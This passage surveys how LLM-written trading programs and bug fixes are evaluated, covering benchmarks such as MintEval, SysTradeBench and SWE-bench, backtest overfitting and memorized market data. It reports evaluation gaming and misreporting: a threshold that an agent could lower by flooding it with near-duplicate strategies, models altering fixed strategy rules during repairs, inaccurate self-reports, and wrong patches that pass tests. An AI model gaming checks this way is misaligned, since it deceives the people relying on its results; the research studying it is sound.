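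In one of Farrag's cases, Claude Haiku reviewed a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced the function by hand from 35 and 21 to 14 and 21, and saw that the next step would repeat the same two numbers forever. Tracing a few prices through a trading program in the same way, and writing down the stop at each bar, would expose a re-anchored stop. But a trading program is harder to trace, because the effect of a mistake may appear only many bars later. The reviewers' questions also differed, since Farrag's models had to decide whether a program satisfied its requirement, while the QuantCode-Bench judge looks for a match with the described strategy. Neither study separates the effect of the better models from that of the easier programs and the stricter question.

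(Farrag's study was a replication, and it turned up a functional check that checked nothing. The released code for one set of programs defined its tests but never called them.)

### Whether the reference deserves its authority

MintEval's results depend on treating the reference as the only right answer. As in the first section's stop-loss example, a program can reasonably check either the low of each bar or only the close. Suppose the reference uses closes, the message doesn't mention this, and the price in the example above briefly touched 97.9 during the third bar. A program that checks lows would sell one bar before the reference does. The two would agree on two of three active bars, for a score of 0.67. MintEval would record the program as a silent failure, although many traders would prefer it to the reference.

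Nobody knows how many of the 55 failures are of this sort. The messages are machine-written, so they may leave out things that a trader would mention, or include things that a trader wouldn't. The references all come from one library, so its builders' conventions decide what counts as correct. Still, unless ambiguity explains all 175 failures that the judge accepted, the judge was wrong to accept some of them. And some errors don't fit any reasonable reading of the request, such as a stop that moves down with the price when it was supposed to be "2% below entry".

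MintEval has no human baseline to compare models against. The closest substitute is in *QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which includes 60 strategy-coding tasks with expert-validated references. The human experts' programs always ran, but their annual returns differed from the reference by 1.52 percentage points on average. GPT-5's differed by 7.72 points, counting only the 52% of its programs that ran. Competent people working from the same description evidently don't reproduce a reference perfectly, so a model shouldn't have to either. But the gap between 1.52 and 7.72 is too large to put down to ordinary differences of interpretation.

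Kang and colleagues' results also support MintEval's decision to compare actions. One small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced only about five programs that ran. Their returns differed from the reference by an average of 2.71 points, less than GPT-5's did, but their maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, differed by 20 points. Anyone who compared only the returns would have thought these programs fairly accurate.

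With ActionMatch, the same mistake can count as a silent failure in a fast strategy and a near miss in a slow one. Suppose a program makes every trade one bar late. On a trade that lasts n bars, it agrees with the reference on n − 1 of n + 1 active bars. That fraction is below 0.9 unless the trade lasts at least 19 bars, or nearly five hours.

The bar-by-bar comparison can also be too lenient. Suppose a reference makes 100 trades that would each last 20 bars, and its stop-loss ends two of them halfway through. A program with no stop-loss would disagree on only 20 of 2,000 active bars and score 0.99, yet those 20 bars may be the only ones that matter to a trader. If the price never reached the stop during the test, the program would count as an exact reproduction. MintEval's reference is a much better oracle than a judge reading code, but as Dijkstra pointed out, testing can't show that a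 program has no bugs. A test on one instrument over one stretch of history may rarely trigger the rules for rare events.

The comparison is at least fair, because both programs run under identical conditions. This matters because backtesting programs can give different results for the same strategy. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs. All five agreed exactly when there were no trading costs. When costs were included, total returns differed by less than 0.75 percentage points for 12 of the strategies, but by as much as 3.71 points for those that traded most heavily.

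Yin and colleagues found that one hard-to-spot cause of such differences was a default setting in Backtrader that divides the commission rate by 100. A user who sets a 0.18% commission is charged 18 cents on a simulated $10,000 trade instead of $18. If a model's program and its reference ran in different frameworks, this kind of difference could look like the model's mistake.

A trader has no reference program, but can still compare two programs written separately from the same request by running them on the same prices. The first bar on which they disagree raises a good question for the trader, such as whether the program should have sold there. Lahiri's TiCoder asks programmers similar questions. Comparing the programs would not reveal an error that both share.

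### Comparing the totals: Market-Bench

An earlier benchmark, *MARKET-BENCH* (Srivastava, Jung and Mateega, 2025), also used reference programs but compared only the final numbers. It gave 13 models the harder job of writing the backtester itself, including the part that simulates the market. The three tasks were buying and selling Microsoft shares at set times, trading on the gap between Coca-Cola's and Pepsi's share prices, and buying or selling shares to offset the risk of a set of options.

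The backtester has to keep track of how many shares are on offer. *Introductory Quantitative Trading*, a page by AfterQuery, the company behind the benchmark, gives the example of an order for 10 shares when only 8 are available. The program must buy 8 and record that they are gone before it handles the next order. MintEval makes the same demand on memory.

Each model had five rounds per task, with different data and settings, and up to three attempts in each round. Srivastava and colleagues then compared figures such as the profit and the largest loss from a peak with those of the reference, and averaged the differences. These are some of the results for the Coca-Cola and Pepsi task:

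| Model | Rounds with a program that ran | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 of 5 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 5 | 107 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 0 of 5 | 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 5 | 193 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 of 5 | 408,991,461 |

Amazon Nova Premier came fourth out of 13 models even though it never produced a program that ran. When a model fails a round, the benchmark assigns it the error it would have had by repeating the starting values to the end, which was 133 for this task. Nine models had larger errors than that, including four whose programs ran in every round.

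The measure is crude because it doesn't adjust for the size of the quantities, so one wildly wrong figure can outweigh all the others. Qwen3 Max's best round on the same task had an error of only 100. The paper also ranks the models by an overall average, but those averages don't match its own figures for the three tasks. The largest errors are probably the least dangerous in practice, since a simulated profit or loss in the hundreds of millions would make anyone suspicious and an error of 193 would not.

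Success in one round is also weak evidence of success in the next. On the Microsoft task, GPT-5.1 Codex-Max had a practically perfect error of 0.002 in its best round, but its average error over all five rounds was 845. A user who checked only the best round would have had good reason to trust the model with the others.

Final totals can show that something is wrong but not where. A bar-by-bar comparison lets a programmer find the first bar where the two programs differ and see what each one did there.

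### Rules that change during repair: SysTradeBench

Both of these benchmarks test a program as the model first wrote it. In practice, people ask for changes, and a model that fixes one problem may alter something else without anyone noticing. *SysTradeBench* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect these unintended changes, which it calls drift. It gave 17 models 12 well-known strategies with fixed rules. Each model had to write a program and a strategy card, a structured summary of the program's rules for buying and selling, its settings and its limits. The model could then repair the program in up to three rounds, changing at most 50 lines each time.

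The benchmark checks for drift in two ways. It first compares the new strategy card with the original, and any change to the rules or settings invalidates the repair. If the card is unchanged, the benchmark runs the old and new programs on 50 bars of artificial prices and compares their signals, positions and trades. It accepts a difference of less than 5% as a likely bug fix and marks the repair as suspicious if the difference is 15% or more.

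Cao and colleagues give the example of a strategy that buys when the price falls below a certain band. A legitimate repair stops the program from buying during the first few bars, when there isn't yet enough data to calculate the band. In the other repair, the model also requires the relative strength index to be below 30, which nobody asked for. The program still runs and may even make more money, but it gives half as many buy signals and is now a different strategy.

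SysTradeBench's comparison on artificial prices resembles MintEval's, but it compares each repaired program with the model's own first version. If that version had a re-anchored stop, a repair that left the stop unchanged would show no drift. The strategy card wouldn't reveal the error either, because it could correctly state "2% below entry" while the code did something else. The scores for fidelity to the rules come mainly from other language models that review the card, and these models have not been required to show that they can detect such a mismatch.

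To get a score, a first version must also pass the benchmark's checks that it runs, gives the same result each time, keeps proper records and avoids look-ahead, the use of information from after the simulated trade. Of all the first versions, 61.8% passed all of them. Passing means that the program is orderly enough to examine, but a program with a re-anchored stop could still pass every check.

Cao and colleagues followed three of the best models through several rounds of repairs to one strategy. After the first round, GPT-5.2's program made 16 trades and gained 11%. After the second, each model's program made one trade and lost 4.6%. After the third, each made 12 trades and gained 22.2%, and by then the three programs were identical, character for character.

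The paper presents that last change as a recovery, but the rules and settings were supposed to stay fixed throughout. If the prices were the same in each round, a program should have kept making the same trades, apart from the effects of bug fixes. The paper doesn't explain which bugs could account for the change from 16 trades to one and then to 12. The third round's instructions also asked for a return of at least 10%, which gave the models a reason to change the strategy instead of repairing it. Without a correct program for comparison, a reader can't tell whether the version that gained 22.2% was the first to follow the rules or the one that strayed furthest from them.

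## Strategies that run as described but show no reliable edge

A program can follow a trader's description exactly, make a healthy profit in a backtest, and still give the trader no good reason to use it. People often take a profitable backtest as a yes to three different questions:

- Is the code faithful? The program should follow the rules in the description.
- Is the backtest honest? The simulation should use only what a trader could have known at the time, and charge what trading would have cost.
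- Is the edge real? An edge is a tendency to earn more than luck would explain, and a real one should persist on new data.

MintEval tests only whether a program follows the trader's description, not whether the backtest is sound or the strategy has a real edge. Any of these can be true without the others. A faithful program may run in a backtest that charges no commission, and a sound backtest may show a profit that was due to luck. A program that re-anchors the stop-loss, contrary to the description, could still have a real edge, though not the one the trader had in mind.

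### What makes a backtest look too good

Look-ahead is easy to introduce by accident. If a program uses a day's closing price to decide whether to buy at that day's opening price, it uses information that wasn't available at the time of the trade. One wrong index in the code can cause this, and it improves the results without producing an error message.

Trading costs include the broker's commission, the spread (the gap between the buying and selling prices) and market impact (the effect of a large order on the price). Small costs add up for a program that trades often. If each purchase and each sale costs 0.03%, a program that buys and sells its whole holding every day pays about 15% a year (250 trading days × 0.06%), so a strategy that gained 12% before costs would lose money.

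Survivorship bias arises when a backtest leaves out companies that failed. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, say a common cause is using today's members of the S&P 500 for a test period that starts many years ago. That list omits companies that have since gone bankrupt and includes companies that joined because their shares had done well. The paper cites estimates that the bias distorts returns by 0.1% to 0.9% a year.

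Published research often leaves these problems uncorrected. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on LLM trading. Of the 75 that had a trading test, 51% deducted no costs and only 9% estimated costs from market data. The median test covered 12 months. Language models coded the papers for the audit, and Zhang sells research tools in this area, but he fixed his predictions in advance and reported that three of the five had failed. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a different collection of 80 systems and found similar gaps, with 47 reporting trading costs and 48 reporting some control for survivorship.

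### Measuring profit against luck

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, which measures how much they vary. Many people first subtract the interest they could have earned on cash. A strategy that returns 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. For comparison, *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.98 for an S&P 500 index fund in 2017–2021 and 0.67 in 2022–2025.

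Luck can change a strategy's Sharpe ratio a lot over a few years. If somebody tries many strategies and reports the best, much of its score is probably luck. This is similar to generating programs until one passes its tests, except that trying more strategies also raises the best score.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the Deflated Sharpe Ratio. It starts with a threshold:

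threshold = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

As *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) explains, the threshold is the Sharpe ratio that the best of N independent strategies without skill would reach on average. N is the number of strategies tried, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, and √V is the standard deviation. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718.

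The second step compares the strategy's own ratio, SR, with the threshold:

Deflated Sharpe Ratio = Φ[(SR − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

SR and the threshold are measured per period, usually a day, and T is the number of periods. The skewness γ₃ and kurtosis γ₄ adjust for returns that are lopsided or have many extreme values. Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the usual pass mark is 0.95. For daily returns the denominator is normally close to 1, so the part inside Φ is roughly the difference between the annualized SR and the annualized threshold, times the square root of the number of years.

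Gençay's best LLM-designed strategy had a ratio of 1.69 over five years, after 102 trials whose ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. The table shows how the same strategy would have fared after a smaller or larger search with the same spread of ratios.

| Strategies tried | Expected best, in standard deviations | Threshold | Deflated Sharpe Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
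| 102 | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.84 | 0.37 |

The strategy and its returns are identical in every row. It passes the threshold after ten trials but not after 102 or 10,000. A reader who sees only the winning backtest can't tell which row applies. A single strategy chosen in advance needs no correction, and its threshold is zero.

Short tests also raise the threshold, because luck spreads the scores more widely. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had 545 recorded trials and 139 days of test data, which put the threshold for one strategy at 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 a year.

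A second measure, the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), estimates how often the best strategy from a search would do worse than most of the others on other data. Gençay divides the price history into 16 blocks. For each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight of them, a program finds the strategy that performs best on those eight and checks its rank on the remaining eight. PBO is the share of splits in which that strategy ranks in the bottom half. Because PBO depends only on rank, a strategy that reliably beats the others gets a low PBO even if it loses money.

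Both measures assume that the backtest's returns are correct. Yin and colleagues point out that a strategy can pass every such correction and still have a noticeably different Sharpe ratio when it is run in another backtesting program.

### A strategy that knew the next day's returns

Gençay tested whether deflating the Sharpe ratio would catch look-ahead by planting a strategy that used each share's return on the following day. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the 2017–2021 data used for designing strategies and 51.5 on the held-out 2022–2025 data. Its Deflated Sharpe Ratio was 1.00, a perfect score, so deflation did not catch the look-ahead.

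Deflation corrects for luck in choosing among valid backtests, but this strategy did well because the program could see the next day's returns. Holding back four years of data did not help either, because the program could see them in those years too.

A smaller leak is more worrying in practice than one that produces a ratio of 35, which anyone would find suspicious. If a leak raised the ratio from 0.3 to 1.5, the strategy would look plausibly good, and neither deflation nor held-out data could distinguish the leak from skill. Someone would have to prevent the leak or find it by inspecting the code or the data.

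To prevent errors, Gençay had the LLM agent build each strategy from a list of approved indicators, calculations and portfolio types instead of writing free-form code. The list left out anything that used future prices, and the software rejected invalid combinations and returned the reason to the model. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can write trading code that faithfully implements a strategy, but they are a cleaner test of whether its strategies have an edge.

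In *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models write a Python function for each request, and the benchmark scores it on measures of return and risk over past prices. Some requests give complete rules, while others give only an investment goal. The score therefore mixes how faithfully the code follows the request with how profitable the strategy is. QuantCode-Bench avoids this by not counting profit.

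### The best of a hundred candidates

In Gençay's main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading shares in 453 large US companies, and 99 were valid. Comparison strategies brought the number of recorded trials to 102. The simulation charged commission, spread, market impact and the cost of borrowing shares.

The best candidate combined the relative strength index with a measure of unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio for 2017–2021 was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. But its Deflated Sharpe Ratio was 0.86, short of 0.95. On the 2022–2025 data, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it gained 4.7% while holding the shares gained 40.8%.

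The PBO for this search was only 0.01 because the strategy kept its high rank among the candidates. But most of those candidates lost money and the strategy itself no longer earned much, so a trader who relied on PBO alone would have been misled about its profitability.

Claude Sonnet 5 tried 39 combinations of indicators, compared with GPT-4.1's 22, but did no better. Its best strategy's ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

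Gençay also looked for strategies that should pass, because an evaluation that rejects everything would be useless. This test used 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, with data from 2007–2016 for design and data from 2017–2025 held out. Gençay calls a strategy certified if the 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio on the held-out data is entirely above zero.

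| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2025 | 95% interval | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | 0.85 | 0.24 to 1.53 | +249% |
| All 39 funds, held equally | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.46 | +108% |
| Trend-following | 0.49 | −0.13 to 1.24 | +55% |
| Random holdings | 0.55 | −0.06 to 1.18 | +23% |
| Best LLM-designed strategy | −0.23 | −0.82 to 0.33 | −21% |

Only the two passive benchmarks passed. The random portfolio made 23% over nine years of data that nobody had used to design it, so even an out-of-sample profit can be weak evidence of skill. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was more useful this time. It was 0.80 on the design data alone, which correctly indicated that the LLM's best strategy was likely to disappoint.

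Gençay's own trading system, which applies weekly rules to gold, failed as well. Gençay rebuilt it so that its entry and exit conditions matched the original on every bar. Because it was a single system specified in advance, its results needed no correction for a search across many strategies. It gained 34% in 2007–2016, then lost 13% in 2017–2025, while gold returned 257%. A long rise in the price of gold is an especially hard test for a system that spends part of its time out of the market, but the system still lost money.

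### How many years an edge needs

A t-statistic is the number of standard errors by which an estimate differs from zero, and researchers commonly want a value of at least 2. For a Sharpe ratio it is roughly:

t = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 therefore needs (2/0.6)² years, or about eleven, to reach t = 2. A ratio of 1 needs four years and a ratio of 0.3 needs 44. These figures assume average luck, so after eleven years a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 has only about an even chance of an observed t above 2. For an 80% chance it needs about 22 years.

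This makes a failure to pass hard to interpret. In another of Gençay's experiments, GPT-4.1 ran a smaller, 18-trial search five times. All five winners were profitable on the 2022–2025 data, with returns of 26% to 33% and Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none of them passed. Their Deflated Sharpe Ratios, which Gençay calculates from the design years, were between 0.15 and 0.29.

Over four years, a ratio of 0.59 to 0.70 gives a t-statistic of only 1.2 to 1.4. The S&P 500 fund had a ratio of 0.67 over the same period, or a t-statistic of about 1.3. Four years was too short for even that fund to pass the test, and it passed only when Gençay used nine years. The five strategies may have a modest edge, or they may have benefited from a period in which shares generally rose.

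The five runs are closer to one result than to five separate ones. All of them produced strategies from the same family, three produced almost the same strategy, and all five used the same four years of prices.

When a strategy fails certification, the evidence so far is not enough to distinguish its results from luck. As Gençay says, this does not prove that the strategy has no edge. A trader may still reasonably decide not to risk money on an unproven strategy, but concluding that LLMs cannot find profitable strategies would go well beyond these results.

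By the same arithmetic, a strategy needs a Sharpe ratio of 2 to reach t = 2 over 12 months, the median length in Zhang's audit. Thirteen papers in the audit stated a usable Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0. A typical headline result over a typical period would therefore only just reach t = 2, before any correction for the number of strategies tried.

Few papers provide the numbers needed for that correction. Only seven of the 75 reported a result adjusted for multiple trials. Another 23 gave a number of trials, but 13 of those counted repeated runs of one setup. Repeated runs show how much a result varies, but the correction depends on how many alternatives the researchers discarded.

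### When the threshold becomes a target

The follow-up paper *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) tested applying the correction during the search, so that an agent accepts a strategy only if it beats the current threshold. Of the 53 searches, 37 used such a threshold, and in 36 of those the agent reported finding nothing it could certify. In the 16 searches without a threshold, the agent always reported a strategy. On held-out data, the 95% interval for every selected strategy included zero, so the threshold mainly changed what the agent reported, not the quality of what it found.

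The only strategy that passed had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on held-out data, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. In this follow-up, certification means only that a strategy's score in the design period beat the threshold.

A moving threshold also creates a new way to cheat. The threshold rises with the number of trials and with the spread of their scores. Adding a mediocre strategy increases the number of trials but reduces the spread, which has the larger effect. After 100 trials, one more with an exactly average score lowers the spread by about 0.5% and raises the factor based on the number of trials by about 0.1%, so the threshold falls by about 0.4%. An agent could therefore help its best strategy pass by submitting many near-copies of average ones.

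Gençay confirmed the effect with a script that produced large numbers of such strategies. The evidence that models do this on their own is weak. The share of near-duplicates was 69% when GPT-4.1 could see the threshold and 65% when it couldn't, with only three runs in each group. In the scripted test, setting a minimum value for the spread worked as a defence, and so did never letting the threshold fall.

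The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which near-copies are not. Gençay estimates that a hundred trials in these searches were equivalent to only six to eight independent ones. If the same was true of the earlier search that produced the ratio of 1.69, then with seven trials and the same spread, the threshold would drop from 1.21 to about 0.66, and the Deflated Sharpe Ratio would rise to about 0.99. The strategy would have passed comfortably, even though it collapsed on new data. This calculation is rough, since near-copies also distort the spread, but it suggests that the result depended heavily on how the trials were counted.

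### Published strategies, tested for longer

Gençay built both the system and its tests, so independent evidence is valuable. Li, Kim and colleagues re-ran two published systems, FinMem and FinAgent, in which an LLM decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold. They started with October 2022 to April 2023, a period for which the FinMem paper had reported good results. The table gives Sharpe ratios for FinMem.

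| Share | Reported | Re-run with GPT-4o-mini | Re-run with GPT-4o | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Netflix | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Amazon | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 | −0.46 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The re-runs differ from each other as well as from the reported figures. Such differences are expected, because the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over six months is about 1.4. Even the reported 2.68 for Tesla, the best of the four, has a t-statistic of only 1.9.

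Li and colleagues then tested both systems on data from 2004 to 2024, choosing shares from the S&P 500's historical members, including companies that later left the market. With five randomly selected shares in each period, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, FinAgent 0.09 and FinMem −0.25. Both systems' differences from buying and holding were statistically significant. This is evidence that they did worse than buying and holding, which is a stronger finding than the absence of a reliable edge.

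They also estimated alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the overall market does not explain. None of the estimates was statistically significant. FinAgent's estimated alpha on shares that had recently risen was 6.6% a year, which would be excellent if it were real, but the p-value was 0.35, too high to rule out chance.

### Models that remember the market

Backtests of LLM strategies have a form of look-ahead that backtests of older software did not. A model trained in 2024 was trained on text about share prices in 2020, so the outcome of a simulated 2020 trade may influence its output even if the backtest supplies only data from before the trade.

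*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) measured this by giving Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asking whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. One question was about Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. The prompt included no headline, but the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

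Across many companies, the model often gave a definite answer for dates before its training data ended in December 2023, but almost never for dates in 2024. Gao and colleagues then had it predict next-day returns from news headlines. Its predictions were more accurate for the companies and dates it seemed to have memorized. This advantage disappeared for 2024, so some of its apparent forecasting skill came from memorization.

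Hiding the dates does not reliably fix the problem. *MemTrial* (2026) tested models that divide money among types of asset and found that their advantage in the years before their training cutoff remained when the dates were hidden. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) instead estimates what a model would answer from memory alone and subtracts that influence from its decision. This correction cut average returns in the 2010–2020 backtests by 67% for the most affected of five models, but barely changed the 2025 Sharpe ratios of the three larger models.

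In these studies the model makes the forecasts or trading decisions itself. A model that writes a strategy has a less direct way to use its memory, but it can still choose rules, settings or shares that its training data describes as successful. Checking the finished program would not reveal this, because the program itself may use only past prices. Gençay's held-out years are partly exposed to this problem, since GPT-4.1's training data runs to mid-2024. But any such memory should have helped its strategies, so it cannot explain their poor results.

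The simplest remedy is to test the strategy on days after the model's training. Zhang found 51 papers whose test period might overlap with the model's training data, and 50 of them neither tested on later days nor used another effective control. But new data arrives one day at a time, and detecting a moderate edge takes many years of it.

An earlier FIDES audit compared the descriptions, code and backtest results of 40 generated strategies. *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) followed ten models as they traded cryptocurrencies with simulated money at live prices for about eight days, and checked whether their decisions, orders, account balances and reports agreed. Every recorded change in cash and holdings matched the recorded trades. The models' own reports were less reliable. For example, DeepSeek's decisions had a valid format 98.7% of the time, but only 14.3% of its reports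 were accurate.

The models could also set limits for themselves, such as a minimum share of the account to keep in cash. In rounds where they proposed trades, they kept to 63% of these limits. The overall figure was 94%, but most of the limits came from rounds in which the model proposed no trades and so had little opportunity to break them. Tian and colleagues draw no conclusions about skill from the profits and losses over those eight days, and a model could have passed all their checks while losing money.

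## Bug fixes that pass a project's own tests: SWE-bench

Someone checking a trading program often has no agreed right answer to compare it with. Checking is easier in established software projects, because their developers have already fixed thousands of bugs and often wrote tests for the fixes. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, uses these past fixes to evaluate AI models. AI companies have routinely quoted scores on it, or on its successors, when releasing new models.

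### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that somebody posted on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. A model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the repair, and it writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. As Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain, two sets of tests then decide whether the patch passes:

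- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, pass on the old code and should go on passing, which is a sign that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

A patch has to pass every test in both sets. The fail-to-pass tests come from the pull request (the proposed change) in which a human developer fixed the bug. The model never sees the tests, so it can't adjust its code to fit them.

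This is a much more demanding check than whether a program runs or places a trade. But the developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular repair, so a wrong patch can pass if the tests miss a case, and a correct patch can fail if they check for a detail that the issue never mentions.

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the worst tasks from SWE-bench. It had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three developers reviewing each task independently. OpenAI then published 500 of the tasks that passed, under the name SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. Nearly half of the 500 come from a single project, the web framework Django.

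In 2025, the data company Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro, which has harder tasks. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and each task includes a human-written list of requirements in addition to the problem description.

### Plausible patches

Researchers worried about weak tests before LLMs existed. Those who built earlier tools for automatic program repair learned to distinguish a plausible patch, which passes the available tests, from a correct one. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes two results from 2015. In one, researchers read 84 plausible patches for Java programs and judged only 11 correct. In the other, most plausible patches amounted to deleting the feature that contained the bug. Deleting code that crashes also removes the crash, and the tests pass if none of them depends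 on what the code did.

Those tools could run the tests while they worked, so they could fit their patches to the tests. A model on SWE-bench can't, so the old results might not apply to it.

Tests for LLM-written code also had gaps. The extended HumanEval tests mentioned earlier come from EvalPlus, a 2023 project that created new test inputs by altering existing ones, for example by repeating or removing an item in a list. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvalPlus produced 80 times more tests. Models' scores fell because programs like the one that turned decimals into whole numbers no longer passed.

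### A patch that passed and was wrong

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. It normally simplifies expressions automatically, but users can turn this off. One user reported that with simplification off, trying to create the point (1, 2) gave the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", even though both coordinates are real numbers.

The error came from a safety check that SymPy runs on the imaginary part of each coordinate before it creates a point. With simplification on, the imaginary part of 1 comes out as 0, which Python treats as false, so there is no error. With simplification off, SymPy leaves the imaginary part of 1 as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so the check treats every point as having an imaginary coordinate.

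The human developer changed the check so that it gives an error only if the imaginary part is definitely not zero. CodeStory, an AI tool, wrote a patch that skips the check whenever simplification is off. The two patches differ on only one kind of input:

| Point | Simplification | Old code | CodeStory's patch | Human fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | on | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| (1, 2) | off | error | accepts | accepts |
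| (i, 1) | on | error | error | error |
| (i, 1) | off | error | accepts | error |

CodeStory's patch makes the change requested in the issue, and it passed the benchmark's tests. But it also lets a user create a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the old code correctly prevented. None of the benchmark's tests covered such a point with simplification off.

### How many passing patches are wrong

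Wang and colleagues found this example while examining 877 passing patches that three AI tools had produced for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developer changed as part of the fix, so the researchers first ran all of the project's test files. They found that 7.8% of the patches failed tests that the human fix passed.

They then built PatchDiff, which uses an LLM to write tests that pass with either the AI patch or the human fix and fail with the other. It found a difference in behaviour in 29.6% of cases. A difference is not necessarily a mistake, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, but couldn't judge the other 51 because the issue descriptions didn't specify the correct behaviour.

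One of the uncertain patches was for Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, which crashed when a user tried to save a certain kind of figure. With the AI patch, the figure saves, but its link to the window on the screen is missing when the user loads it again. The human fix keeps that link available. The person who reported the issue asked only for the crash to stop, so the issue's text isn't enough to judge whether the AI patch is good enough.

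Counting only the definite mistakes, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong and that this inflates the tools' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). If all the uncertain patches were also wrong, the same calculation would put the share of wrong patches at about 31%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about what the users wanted, which more testing wouldn't resolve.

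In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong patches across the public leaderboards. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran those tests on both the AI patches and the human fixes, and reviewed any differences in the results by hand. In one task, a function that fits curves to data must handle missing values. The original test removes the x and y values together. An AI patch handled this case but gave an error when only x was missing.

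They also found bugs in the software that reads the test results. It sometimes read a line of description in the log as the name of a test, so the benchmark missed the real one. Fixing this alone exposed 79 wrong patches on Verified. With the new tests added, the total was 169 on Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version.

The corrections changed scores only slightly, but enough to alter the rankings. Eleven of 45 entries on the Verified leaderboard changed rank, as did 18 of 44 on Lite. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, both had 53.6%.

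UTBoost found inadequate tests in only 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. *SWE-ABS*, a later project with the same first author (Yu), strengthened the tests for about half of the 500. Its system first writes tests for code near the fix that the existing tests don't reach. It then has an LLM write deliberately wrong patches that still pass, and adds tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

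The new tests may not always be fair. In one Django task, the code has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password. The new one uses a password stored as a number, and 25 patches that had passed the original test fail the new one because they don't convert the number to text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. But the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably call the new test too strict. Their system is meant to detect and loosen tests that fit only the human fix, though an LLM does much of this too.

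The estimates therefore suggest that about 11% to 20% of passing patches are wrong, though they cover different systems and use different definitions of "wrong". The SWE-Proof study described earlier found flaws in about a quarter of one newer model's passing fixes. On any of these figures, most passing patches are correct, but too many are wrong to assume that a patch is correct because it passes.

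### Tests that reject correct fixes

Studies of passing patches can't reveal correct patches that failed the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

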